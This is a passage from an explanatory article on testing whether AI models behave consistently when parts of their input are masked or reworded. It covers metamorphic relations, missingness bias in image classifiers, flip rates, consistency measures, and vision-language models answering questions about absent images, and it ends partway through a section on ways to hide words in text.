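# Testing whether a model's behaviour stays stable when its input is masked or reframed

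## What a stability test asks

In a stability test, the tester hides part of an artificial intelligence model's input, or presents the same content differently, and checks whether the model still behaves as it should. For instance, a program that labels a photograph "dog" should still return "dog" after the tester blacks out the lawn behind the animal. Testers use the method on both images and text. It supplements the more usual measure, accuracy, which is the share of test examples a model gets right.

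A model's overall accuracy can stay nearly the same when rewording changes whether it answers individual questions correctly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models several wordings of the same factual and mathematical questions. GPT-3.5, an older model, answered 52.3 percent of 511 factual questions correctly in their original wording. When the researchers used each question's most common grade across all wordings instead, the figure was 52.7 percent. The two grades differed for 16.5 percent of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average.

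### The four parts of a test

A stability test starts from a base input, which is the original image or text. The tester changes a copy of it to make a variant, and usually makes more than one. The test also has an expected relation, a rule for whether the model's behaviour should stay the same or change on the variant. The tester runs the model on both inputs and compares its behaviour. A different answer on the variant is called a flip, and the expected relation determines whether the flip is a failure.

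The tester has to set this rule before the test, because almost any result looks reasonable afterwards. If the model's answer changes from "dog" to "sheep" when the lawn is removed from the image, testers can always persuade themselves that the lawn was a legitimate clue.

A tester can make a variant in two ways, by masking the input or by reframing it. Masking removes information by deleting part of the input, covering it or replacing it with a filler. Reframing presents the same content in other words, in another format, as a loss instead of a gain, or from another viewpoint, and should leave the information intact. But a paraphrase can change the meaning, so the tester needs an equivalence check, which confirms that the variant should still get the same answer. Masking can also add something to the input. If a black rectangle covers part of a picture, the model may react to the rectangle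 rather than to the loss of what lies under it, a problem called missingness bias.

The tester also has to decide which aspects of the behaviour to compare. This is easy when the output is a single label. For free text, Karlgren, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task*, accept that a language model may match the style of its answer to the style of the prompt (the text a user gives it), as people do in conversation, and they look for changes in content. Two of their prompts describe a partner who has taken the user's car keys and does not want the user to meet friends alone. The partner is a boyfriend in one prompt and a girlfriend in the other. Viking, a language model for the Nordic languages, generally expressed some worry about both, but its answer about the girlfriend opened by calling her supportive. A tester who recorded only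 whether the answer expressed worry would have missed this difference.

### How models turn an input into an answer

A classifier is a model that assigns its input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog", "cat" and "lawn". It first computes a raw score for each class, and these scores are the logits. A function named softmax then turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to one:

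pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The model's answer is the class with the highest probability, and testers often read that probability as the model's confidence. Masking the input may lower the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the answer, and a test that records only the answer will miss the drop.

Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the grid of pixels and combines neighbouring patterns into larger ones, layer by layer. It needs a complete grid, so a tester who hides a region must put something in its place. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches of perhaps 16 by 16 pixels and relates every patch to every other. With this design, the tester can leave patches out altogether.

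Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A masked language model such as BERT learns by filling blanks in sentences using the words on both sides, so it has a placeholder token that stands for a hidden word. The models behind chatbots generate text from left to right. They compute a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, pick one, append it and repeat. Most of these models have no placeholder for a hidden word.

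The program divides the logits by the sampling temperature, T, before it applies softmax and picks the next token. If there are two candidate tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.88 at T = 0.5, 0.73 at T = 1 and 0.62 at T = 2. At T = 0 the program, by convention, always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures the same input can give different answers on different runs, so a tester has to know how much the answers vary on identical input (the repeat baseline) before attributing a changed answer to the masking or reframing.

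### Three expected relations

A variant of the input can keep the correct answer the same, change it, or leave too little evidence to determine it. The table shows each case for the task of naming the main object in a photograph of a dog on a lawn, and for the task of judging whether the sentence "The film was not good" expresses a positive or negative opinion.

| Expected relation | Photograph (base answer: "dog") | Sentence (base answer: "negative") |
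|---|---|---|
| The answer should stay | Lawn hidden | "The film was no good" |
| The answer should change | Dog hidden | "The film was good" ("not" removed) |
| The answer is undetermined | Nearly everything hidden | "The film" |

The relation depends on the task as much as on the variant. If the task were to name the ground surface, hiding the lawn would remove what the model has to name. *BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) gives a text example, a news sentence about a footballer who has signed a new contract. Negating the sentence reverses its claim, but a topic classifier should label both versions as sports.

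Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned the first two relations into standard test types in *Beyond Accuracy*. In an invariance test, the answer should stay the same. In a directional test, the tester states which way it should move, or at least which way it should not. They ran both types on Google's commercial sentiment classifier of the time, using tweets about airlines. Swapping one place name for another changed the prediction in 20.8 percent of cases, although the place has no bearing on whether a tweet is friendly. Adding phrases such as "You are lame." to the end of a tweet, which should not raise the sentiment score, raised it by more than 0.1 in 34.6 percent of cases. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts these kinds of changes to large language models.

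A model that ignored its input would pass a test made up only of variants that should leave the answer unchanged. Jang and colleagues tested BERT and similar models on variants that should change the answer as well as variants that should not. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the smaller version of BERT wrongly changed its answer on 20.5 percent of paraphrased items and wrongly kept its answer on 87.2 percent of items rewritten to mean the opposite. Keeping an answer after the meaning has changed, or after the evidence for it has been removed, is called over-stability.

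When nearly all of an input is hidden, no particular label is right, but the tester can still check the model's confidence. A classifier should spread its probability over many classes, and a model that writes text should decline to guess. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched the images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, for small sets of pixels that suffice for a confident prediction. The classifiers stayed confident with 95 percent of the image masked, when people could no longer make out any salient feature in the rest. Because the researchers searched for these pixels, the result does not show that a random 5 percent would be enough. They also found that the border pixels of photographs in ImageNet, a much larger collection, are enough to train and test a classifier on, which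 suggests that pixels meaningless to a person can still be real statistical evidence of the class. Relying on such evidence is a fault if it holds only within the collection, as it probably often does.

### Metamorphic testing

This way of testing comes from software engineering. A "test oracle" is any way of deciding whether a program's output is correct, and many programs have no practical oracle. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) includes machine learning models among these programs, because the right output may be unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

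Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way around the problem and illustrated it with a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network it is hard to verify that a path is the shortest. But if every connection runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has an error, even if nobody knows the right distance. The tester can also pick a point v on the returned path and check that the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y add up to the total. The swap test isn't valid if some connections are one-way, because the two distances can then correctly differ. The relations expected for images and text also depend on conditions, which are usually less obvious.

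Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, state the general form. For a program f and two inputs x₁ and x₂:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Whenever the input relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the output relation Rₒ must hold between the outputs. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₁) should equal f(x₂). Software testers call the base input the source input and the variant the follow-up input. They call the whole implication a metamorphic relation, and it serves as the expected relation. Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers on language processing. Most often, the two outputs should be equivalent, and the next most common requirement is that they differ.

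None of this requires labelled answers, that is, examples for which a person has recorded the correct output. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, makes the economic case: a tester defines a relation once and can then apply it to millions of automatically generated inputs, whereas people have to label examples one at a time. In one test that Cho and colleagues ran, GPT-4 had to say whether one sentence follows from another. It gave "neutral" for the original pair and "entailment" for a paraphrase of it. Both answers cannot be right if the paraphrase is a fair one, so the tester has found an error without knowing the correct answer to either. (The first was correct, as it happens.)

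Stability tests can raise false alarms because a paraphrase only roughly preserves meaning, whereas negating a number leaves its square exactly the same. Cho and colleagues inspected by hand a sample of the violations they found in three language models, and about 62 percent were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that went too far or not far enough. For example, a routine for adding misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

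### Stability is not correctness

A classifier that returns "cat" for every photograph passes every test in which the answer should stay the same, even though it mislabels the dog whether or not the lawn is hidden. Language models do something similar on part of their inputs. Cho and colleagues had labels for their base inputs, so they could check whether the answers were right as well as whether the relation held. In about 27 percent of the test groups, the relation held although the answer to the base input was wrong. In another 11 percent, the relation failed although the answer to the base input was right. Checking the answers against labels alone would have missed this second group, though with so many false alarms, some of these cases won't be faults.

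Nor does high accuracy imply stability. Jang and colleagues measure inconsistency, for variants on which the answer should stay, as

inconsistency = 1 − (pairs with the same answer) / (all pairs)

and work through a made-up case of ten items whose correct answer is always "true". The model gets the first eight right and the last two wrong. On the variants it gets the first two wrong and the last eight right. Accuracy is 80 percent both times, but the answers differ on four items out of ten, so the inconsistency is 40 percent.

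Asking a model the same question again does not expose an error it makes consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected wrong answers that language models had given at temperature zero, then drew 15 more answers to each of those questions at temperature 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A method that looks for disagreement among samples worked well on the varying errors but did roughly as well as guessing on the self-consistent ones. However, different models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

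### Meanings of "consistency"

Language researchers mostly discuss stability as "consistency". Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no commonly agreed definition. Some papers don't define the word at all. Jang and colleagues offer a workable division into semantic, logical and factual consistency.

Semantic consistency is the ability to make the same decision on texts that mean the same thing. It corresponds to reframing tests in which the answer should not change.

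Logical consistency is the ability to make decisions without contradiction, and Jang and colleagues distinguish four kinds. Negational consistency requires different predictions for texts with opposite meanings. BERT-type models often violate it by filling the blanks after "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with the same word. Symmetric consistency requires the same prediction when two texts swap places, in tasks where their order should not matter. Transitive consistency requires that a model which accepts that X implies Y and Y implies Z also accept that X implies Z. Additive consistency requires that a model which labels each of two sentences "positive" also give that label to the two combined.

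Factual consistency is the ability to produce outputs that do not contradict common facts or the given context, such as a summary that adds nothing false to the article. A tester cannot establish it by comparing the model's answers with each other, because the answers must be checked against the facts or the article.

Novikova and colleagues also separate two procedures whose results papers report as "consistency". The tester either varies the input and compares the answers, or samples several answers to the same input. In the second procedure, a high temperature can inflate the inconsistency because it makes the model sample tokens that it would normally be unlikely to produce. Two papers can therefore report the same consistency score even though one measured sensitivity to wording and the other measured random variation between samples.

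## Hiding parts of an image and changing the view

An image classifier normally does no random sampling, so it returns the same output every time it gets the same picture. If its answer changes when part of the picture is masked or the view is changed, the edit caused it. The tester still has to find out what about the edit was responsible. In a masked picture, it may be the lost content or the mask itself.

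### How to run a masking test

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a convolutional network locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. These probabilities form an occlusion map, which shows where covering the picture lowers the probability most. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it became "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left the ball in view. It's hard to call that change a fault, since the ball was then the clearest object left. In a picture of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

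Zeiler and Fergus showed three such pictures, which is enough to illustrate the method, but measuring a failure rate requires many pictures and some decisions about how to mask them. The tester first chooses which regions to hide. A sliding square covers every position in turn, and random patches cover parts of the picture regardless of content. The tester can also rank the patches by relevance and hide the most or least relevant first. The ranking often comes from a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects a model's output.

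The tester next decides how much of the image to hide. Many classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which divide into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so hiding 25 percent means hiding 49 patches. Testing several percentages is best, because a single one can fall below or above the point where the answers start to change. If the patches are chosen at random, the tester should also generate several masks for each picture, since one mask may cover the object by chance.

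The tester then chooses what replaces the hidden patches, such as black pixels, and uses the same replacement whatever share of the image is hidden. The flip rate at each share is the fraction of pictures whose answer differs from the base answer. Plotted against the share hidden, the flip rate should stay near zero until the masks reach the object if the least relevant patches are hidden first, and rise early if the most relevant are hidden first. If both curves rise early, either the ranking is wrong or the model is reacting to the masks themselves.

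### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how strongly image classifiers react to the mask itself. They removed, step by step, patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, they painted the patches black, while for a ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the patches altogether. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token that also encodes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. The researchers deleted the hidden patches' tokens after this encoding, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions and the model received no filler.

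Blacking out a random half of each photograph shifted the ResNet's answers towards a few classes, including "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". Depending on which patches were black, the ResNet labelled one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, while the ViT labelled it as either a flatworm or a sea slug. The ResNet's answers changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, so the loss of important content is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes. The ViT's answers stayed the same even with large parts of the picture removed.

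Changing an answer from one breed of dog to another is less serious than changing it from a dog to a maze. The researchers therefore used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to score how close each new answer was to the old one. When 25 percent of the picture was black, the ResNet's new answers were largely irrelevant to the picture, while the ViT's were still related to its original ones.

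The two models had different replacement rules, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the architecture. Jain and colleagues also ran the ViT-S with black patches. It showed much less bias than the ResNet, though more than it did with dropped tokens, so part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself.

Other colours did not help the ResNet. The researchers tried the average colour of the dataset, one random colour per picture and a random colour for every pixel, and the results closely resembled those for black. Blurring the hidden patches reduced the bias but left information behind, as the researchers could still roughly tell what was in pictures they had blurred completely. Increasing the patch size reduced the bias only when the patches were very large.

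Retraining worked better. The researchers trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs with a random half of the patches blacked out, and its answers were much more stable under masking. Retraining the ViT in the corresponding way changed little. But a retrained network is a different model from the one the tester wanted to examine, so its results may not apply to the original.

Jain and colleagues also tested models that list all the objects in photographs of everyday scenes. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs, except for any part of a person inside the box around another object, and compared the lists of other objects before and after. The ResNet's lists changed more than the ViT's. Some changes may be legitimate, because a person's posture can help identify an object that is hard to make out, but this should affect both models.

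### A failed comparison of explanations

Many methods for explaining a model's answers also use masking. One of them, LIME, makes many copies of a picture with different random regions hidden and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a linear formula that predicts a class's logit from which regions are visible. A region's weight in this formula is its importance score, and the highest-scoring regions are the explanation.

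Jain and colleagues generated LIME explanations from 1,000 masked copies of each picture and repeated this with eight masking colours. If the explanations described how the classifier uses the picture, the masking colour should hardly matter. But for the ResNet-50, the top regions under two different colours agreed almost as poorly as random selections. Explanations for the ViT with dropped tokens do not depend on a masking colour, because the masked regions are removed instead of filled in.

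The researchers then ran a standard check on explanations, hiding the regions that an explanation ranked highest and counting how many answers stayed the same. If those regions matter to the model, hiding them should change its answer sooner than hiding arbitrary ones. The researchers compared each model's own explanation with one from a copy trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture and a random ranking. On the ResNet, answers changed at roughly the same rate with all four. On the ViT, they changed fastest with its own explanation, followed by the copy's, while the ResNet's explanation and the random ranking had little effect.

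The check failed on the ResNet because black patches flip its answers wherever they are placed. After the researchers retrained the ResNet with masks, its own explanation performed best. Someone who tested only the original ResNet could have concluded, without justification, that LIME is useless or that the model has no important regions.

### A formula for the bias

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows the same problem in a medical setting. A vision transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", but when the researchers blacked out irrelevant regions, it returned "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, the errors tended towards "healthy", even when the researchers left the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be, unmasked.

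They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. Let p(c) be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share of masked inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

bias = Σ q(c) · ln( q(c) / p(c) ), summed over all classes c

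Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 clean scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy". On the masked copies, it labels 20 "tumor" and 80 "healthy". The bias is then

0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.5) + 0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.5) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193

If masking left the class shares unchanged, the result would be zero. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping p and q in this example gives 0.223. If the model never predicts some class on clean inputs but predicts it on masked ones, the formula gives infinity, which can easily happen with 1,000 classes and a small sample.

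Jain and colleagues reported the entropy of the predicted classes, −Σ q(c) · ln q(c), which falls as the predictions concentrate on fewer classes. When the clean predictions are spread evenly over K classes, the bias equals ln K minus this entropy, so the two measures give the same information. In the example, ln 2 is 0.693 and the entropy of the masked predictions is 0.500, so the bias is again 0.193.

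Both measures miss flips that cancel out. If ten of 100 scans change from "tumor" to "healthy" and ten others change the opposite way, the bias is zero although a fifth of the answers flipped, so a tester should report the flip rate as well. The formula also doesn't distinguish distortions from justified changes. A mask that covers the tumour should move the answer towards "healthy", so a shift in the class shares is evidence of missingness bias only if the masks leave the relevant regions visible.

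A model's built-in way of representing missing data is not always the safest choice. Sridhar and colleagues studied XGBoost, a program that predicts from tables of numbers with many small decision trees and accepts empty cells. They found that leaving cells empty made the bias worse on two medical datasets. The same paper introduces MCal, a correction fitted after training.

### Looking for clues outside the object

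Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, test whether a model relies on an object's surroundings. They take a picture that the model classifies correctly, drop each of its 196 tokens in turn, and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for tokens outside the box around the object by the average fall for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings mattered more than the object.

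A second ratio compares the most influential token outside the box with the most influential one inside. It can reveal the influence of a small watermark, which averaging over all the surroundings would dilute. Watermarks and background artefacts were common sources of influence in the ImageNet classes where many images had high ratios. Kang and colleagues also found that models with the same architecture relied on such clues to very different degrees, depending on how they were trained.

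Removing one token at a time misses evidence that occurs twice. If either of two visible wheels is enough for the answer "car", dropping a patch from one of them changes little, so both wheels look unimportant. The first ratio also becomes unstable when the average inside the box is close to zero. Hiding larger groups of patches helps with both problems but locates the evidence less precisely.

### Crops and small shifts

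A tester can also change the view of the picture. Cropping cuts off the edges, so it is partly a masking test. Shifting the picture by one pixel removes almost nothing, and no person would change their answer because of it.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with four kinds of one-pixel change:

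- They cut a random square out of the picture, enlarged or reduced it to the size the network expects, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the whole picture so that its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours continued from the picture's edge.
- They left the small picture in place on its black background and changed its size by one pixel.

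The chance that the top answer changed depended heavily on the set-up and approached 30 percent in the worst cases. Moving the crop changed the answer in 6 percent of cases for one published ResNet-50 and in 14 percent for another from a different software package. With the small picture on black, the rates were 20 and 29 percent. These rates are for an ordinary shift of a fixed size, because the researchers did not search for a harmful one.

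A flip may mean little if the top two classes were nearly tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. For the two ResNet-50 versions on the black background, it changed by about 0.09 on average, which is too much for near ties to explain all the flips.

Subsampling is one reason a convolutional network's answer can change when an object shifts. The network applies the same filters everywhere, so a shifted object should produce shifted features and the same answer. But most of these networks also discard some positions to save computation. Suppose a filter's output along one row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the network keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh values. The 1 is in fourth place, so it is lost. If the object moves one pixel to the left, the 1 moves to third place and is kept. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks in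 the study, reduces each dimension by a factor of 60 in total, so only one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave its features intact.

Training on random crops compensated for this mainly when pictures resembled the training data. The chance of a flip was close to zero for those pictures but approached 30 percent for the most unusual ones, even with the crop method used in training. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it, so a network will look more stable on a test set of typical photographs than it is on, say, footage from a fixed camera.

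These networks date from the mid-2010s, so their flip rates are not reliable estimates for current models. However, according to *Lost in Translation* (2024), modern networks still struggle with small realistic transformations.

### Rotation and viewpoint

Rotating a photograph turns everything in it together, while changing the viewpoint shows different sides of the object. To change the viewpoint, a tester needs new photographs or a three-dimensional model.

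Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, bought detailed 3D models of objects from road scenes, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and kept the 30 most realistic. They first checked that Inception-v3, a convolutional network, could recognise images rendered from these models. It recognised 83 percent of the rendered objects in common views, compared with 77 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Without this check, a low score on unusual views might only have meant that the network could not handle computer graphics.

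They then placed each object at random positions and angles against a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified only 3.09 percent of these poses correctly. Two other classifiers trained on ImageNet also misclassified almost all of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently got wrong. Changing the lighting made little difference.

The 3.09 percent figure should be interpreted cautiously because the random poses included distant objects, which take up little of the picture, and views from which a person might find the object hard to name. Alcorn and colleagues themselves consider the task of assigning an arbitrary pose to a class ill-posed. The network was also less confident when it was wrong, with a median probability of 0.21 for its answer, compared with 0.41 when it was right.

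Another of their experiments is closer to a stability test. They started from poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one setting at a time, trying 100 random values. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees for tipping the object forwards or backwards, 9 degrees for rolling it sideways and 10 degrees for turning it around its vertical axis. A horizontal shift of 2 pixels could also cause an error. These are the smallest harmful changes found in many tries, so they do not show that a typical turn of 8 degrees causes an error.

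Training AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the failed poses cut its error rate on the same objects from 99.67 to 6.7 percent. On new objects from the same classes, it was still wrong 89.2 percent of the time. Testers should therefore evaluate such a repair on objects kept out of the training set.

### Corruption and the flip rate

Noise, fog and compression reduce the quality of a picture but, within limits, do not change its subject. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned such changes into two public test sets. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital, at five levels of severity each. The tester compares the model's answers with the correct labels. To make easy and hard corruptions comparable, the benchmark adds up a model's error rates over the five levels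 of each corruption and divides the sum by AlexNet's.

Averaged over all 15 corruptions, a ResNet-50 scored 76.7 percent, which means it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet, but it also made fewer errors on clean pictures. When the researchers subtracted each model's clean error rate first, the ResNet-50 scored 105.0 percent, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's. By this measure, the ResNet-50 was no more stable than AlexNet, even though it was more accurate. Some later networks were more stable, with a ResNeXt-50 scoring 88.6 percent and the larger ResNeXt-101 scoring 80.1 percent.

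ImageNet-P needs no labels. From each picture it makes a sequence of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the one before, for example by sliding the picture one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the top answer changes:

flip probability = (steps with a changed answer) / (all steps)

The flip rate divides a model's flip probability by AlexNet's on the same kind of sequence. When the picture's scale changed gradually, a ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6 percent, or nearly five answer changes in 30 steps. A ResNet-50's flip rate averaged 58.0 percent over all the kinds of change, so it flipped a little more than half as often as AlexNet. Since the flip rate doesn't show how often AlexNet flips, a tester should report the flip probability too.

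For sequences of random noise, where the frames have no natural order, the benchmark compares each frame with the clean picture instead of the previous frame. The two methods can give very different results. If a model answers "dog, dog, cat, cat, cat", the answer flips in one of four steps, or 25 percent, but three of the four later answers differ from the first, or 75 percent. Counting steps measures how often the answer changes between consecutive frames, while comparing with the first frame measures how often it differs from the original answer.

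### Asking about an image that is not there

A vision-language model takes a picture and a text, usually a question, and writes an answer. A tester can remove the entire picture and keep the question. The model should then decline, because no answer about the picture can be right. If it instead describes a picture it was not given, researchers call the result a mirage.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers in two runs. M(x, q) gives the model the picture x and the question q, and M(∅, q) gives it the question alone. If the model answers the second run as if it had seen a picture, it has clearly failed. It is harder to tell whether its answer in the first run relied on the picture. The two answers may agree because the model ignored the picture, or because the picture shows what the question led the model to expect. *Mirage Probes* therefore treats the comparison as only indirect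 evidence that the model did not use the picture.

Mirages are common in current models. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 vision-language models on 19,004 samples from ten subject areas and found mirage rates between 57.3 and 75.0 percent. They also built a detector that uses a separate model to check how well a question matches the picture and withholds the answer if the match is poor. This reduced the rate to 7.5 percent, which suggests that a separate model can often detect a mismatch, though the detector did not make the answering models themselves more stable.

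A model's reasoning does not reliably show whether it used the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models described pictures they had not been given, and that these descriptions were not noticeably different from those written with a real picture. The models' accuracy also rose significantly when the question named the test set it came from, probably because they had learned the patterns of published test sets, and perhaps some of the questions, from their training data.

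A high score on visual questions is weak evidence of vision unless the tester also reports the score without images. In an earlier study cited by *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one frontier model answered three quarters of the questions correctly with no image. A model that follows its instructions also has to guess if a multiple-choice question has no "cannot tell" option.

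*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tests models with the right picture, a blank picture, and a wrong picture (a real one of the same kind, but not the one the question is about). A second model judges each response against a caption of the picture shown, and the researchers checked this judge against 420 human labels. Before extra training, the mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures ranged from 0.450 to 0.882, depending on the model. Afterwards it ranged from 0.029 to 0.181. The training eliminated mirages on blank pictures, so a test that used only blank pictures would have missed the remaining mirages, which all involved wrong pictures.

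The trained models also declined to answer some questions when shown the correct picture. A model that always declines would have a mirage rate of zero, just as a classifier that always returns "cat" never flips its answer. The test includes the correct picture to detect such a model.

### Controls for an image test

The first control is to repeat the test with several different kinds of replacement rule. Jain and colleagues got nearly the same biased result with black, average and random colours, so agreement among flat colours does not prove that the colour had no effect.

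| Replacement rule | What the model receives | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or random colour | Patches with sharp edges | Strong bias in convolutional networks |
| Blur | A faint version of the hidden part | Leaks information and still causes some bias |
| Plausible filler from another model | Invented content | The filler can add clues or artefacts of its own |
| Dropped tokens | Only the remaining patches | Not possible in a convolutional network |

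The tester should also hide irrelevant regions of the same total size, using the same replacement rule. Suppose that hiding part of the object flips 30 percent of the answers. If hiding an equal area of background flips 25 percent, most of the 30 percent may be due to the masks themselves. If it flips only 2 percent, the loss of the object is a much better explanation. Zeiler and Fergus used a similar comparison when they covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and measured how consistently the network's internal features changed. At the fifth layer, their inconsistency score was between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose, and 0.107 for random parts of the dog. At the seventh layer, the scores were all about 0.07, so the low scores for the eyes and nose are informative only at the fifth layer, where random parts scored higher.

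A person who knows the task can mark the irrelevant regions before the test. For medical scans, this person has to be a specialist. A saliency map is a poor way to choose these regions because it shows what a model responds to, whether or not the task depends on it.

Finally, people who have not seen the base input should look at the variants and name what they can still make out. If they can't identify the dog, the model's answer is no longer expected to stay the same, so a flip is not a fault. If they can still identify it in a variant that was supposed to hide it, the mask has left visible evidence of the dog. This happens with blur, and also with a mask that follows the dog's outline and so reveals its shape. However, people cannot establish that a variant contains no usable evidence, because pixels that mean nothing to them can still indicate the class, as Carter and colleagues found.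 If people can make out nothing in a variant, the tester should record the model's confidence separately and leave the variant out of the flip rate.

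## Hiding parts of a text

Deleting a word from a sentence leaves a shorter string, which any language model accepts as input. Jain and colleagues therefore describe words as easy to remove from a sentence, unlike objects in a picture. But the gap itself may still affect a model's output, and in experiments on text classifiers, the choice of rule for replacing removed words sometimes changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

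### Choosing what to hide

The tester first chooses the unit to hide. Language models split many words into several tokens, and hiding one token can leave a misleading remainder, such as "watchable" from "unwatchable". Hiding whole words is safer, and names or fixed phrases should be hidden whole. Hiding whole sentences keeps the rest grammatical, which helps with long documents. If a system searches for documents and pastes them into the prompt, the unit can be an entire retrieved passage.

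Some parts of the input should stay visible. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared ways of hiding text from classifiers. Four of their six datasets pair a document with a question or claim. They never hid the question or claim, because it tells the model what to do with the document. The instruction in a chatbot prompt should stay visible for the same reason.

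The tester can choose the hidden units at random, ask people to mark them, or rank them by their importance to the model. Rankings vary in quality. Hase and colleagues allowed several methods about 1,000 runs of the model each to find a few words that preserve its confidence in its answer. LIME, which fits a linear formula to many masked copies, did worse in nine of ten comparisons than a search that tried random selections and kept the best. LIME was better at finding words whose removal lowers the confidence, outperforming random search in seven of ten comparisons. The only method that consistently outperformed random search started from ten random selections and repeatedly swapped hidden words for visible ones, keeping a swap if it improved the score.

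The tester should report both the number and the percentage of tokens hidden. The inputs in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, average about 24 tokens, so hiding 20 percent removes about five. In Evidence Inference, a set of questions about medical trials, the documents average more than 480 tokens, so hiding 20 percent removes nearly 100. As with pictures, each text needs several random masks.

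### Five replacement rules

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the tester wants to hide "superb" in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". Hase and colleagues compared five rules for doing this, which are shown in the table.

| Replacement rule | What the classifier receives | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The plot is thin but the acting is" | Text input |
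| Mask token | The same words, followed by the placeholder token | A model that has such a token |
| Zero embedding | The full sentence, with zeros for the numbers that represent "superb" | The model's internals |
| Blocked attention | The full sentence, but the other tokens cannot draw on "superb" | The model's internals |
| Averaging over fillers | Several sentences, ending in "good", "weak" and so on | Class probabilities and a second model that proposes fillers |

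Deleting a word can also change how the remaining words are arranged. If the tester deletes "thin" instead of "superb", the classifier receives "The plot is but the acting is superb". Every token after the gap moves one position earlier, and "is" and "but" become adjacent.

A tester can also hide a token by giving it a zero embedding. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the tester then replaces the hidden token's numbers with zeros. The model still has to process the zeros as input, so they are not neutral, and they are probably unlike the inputs it was trained on.

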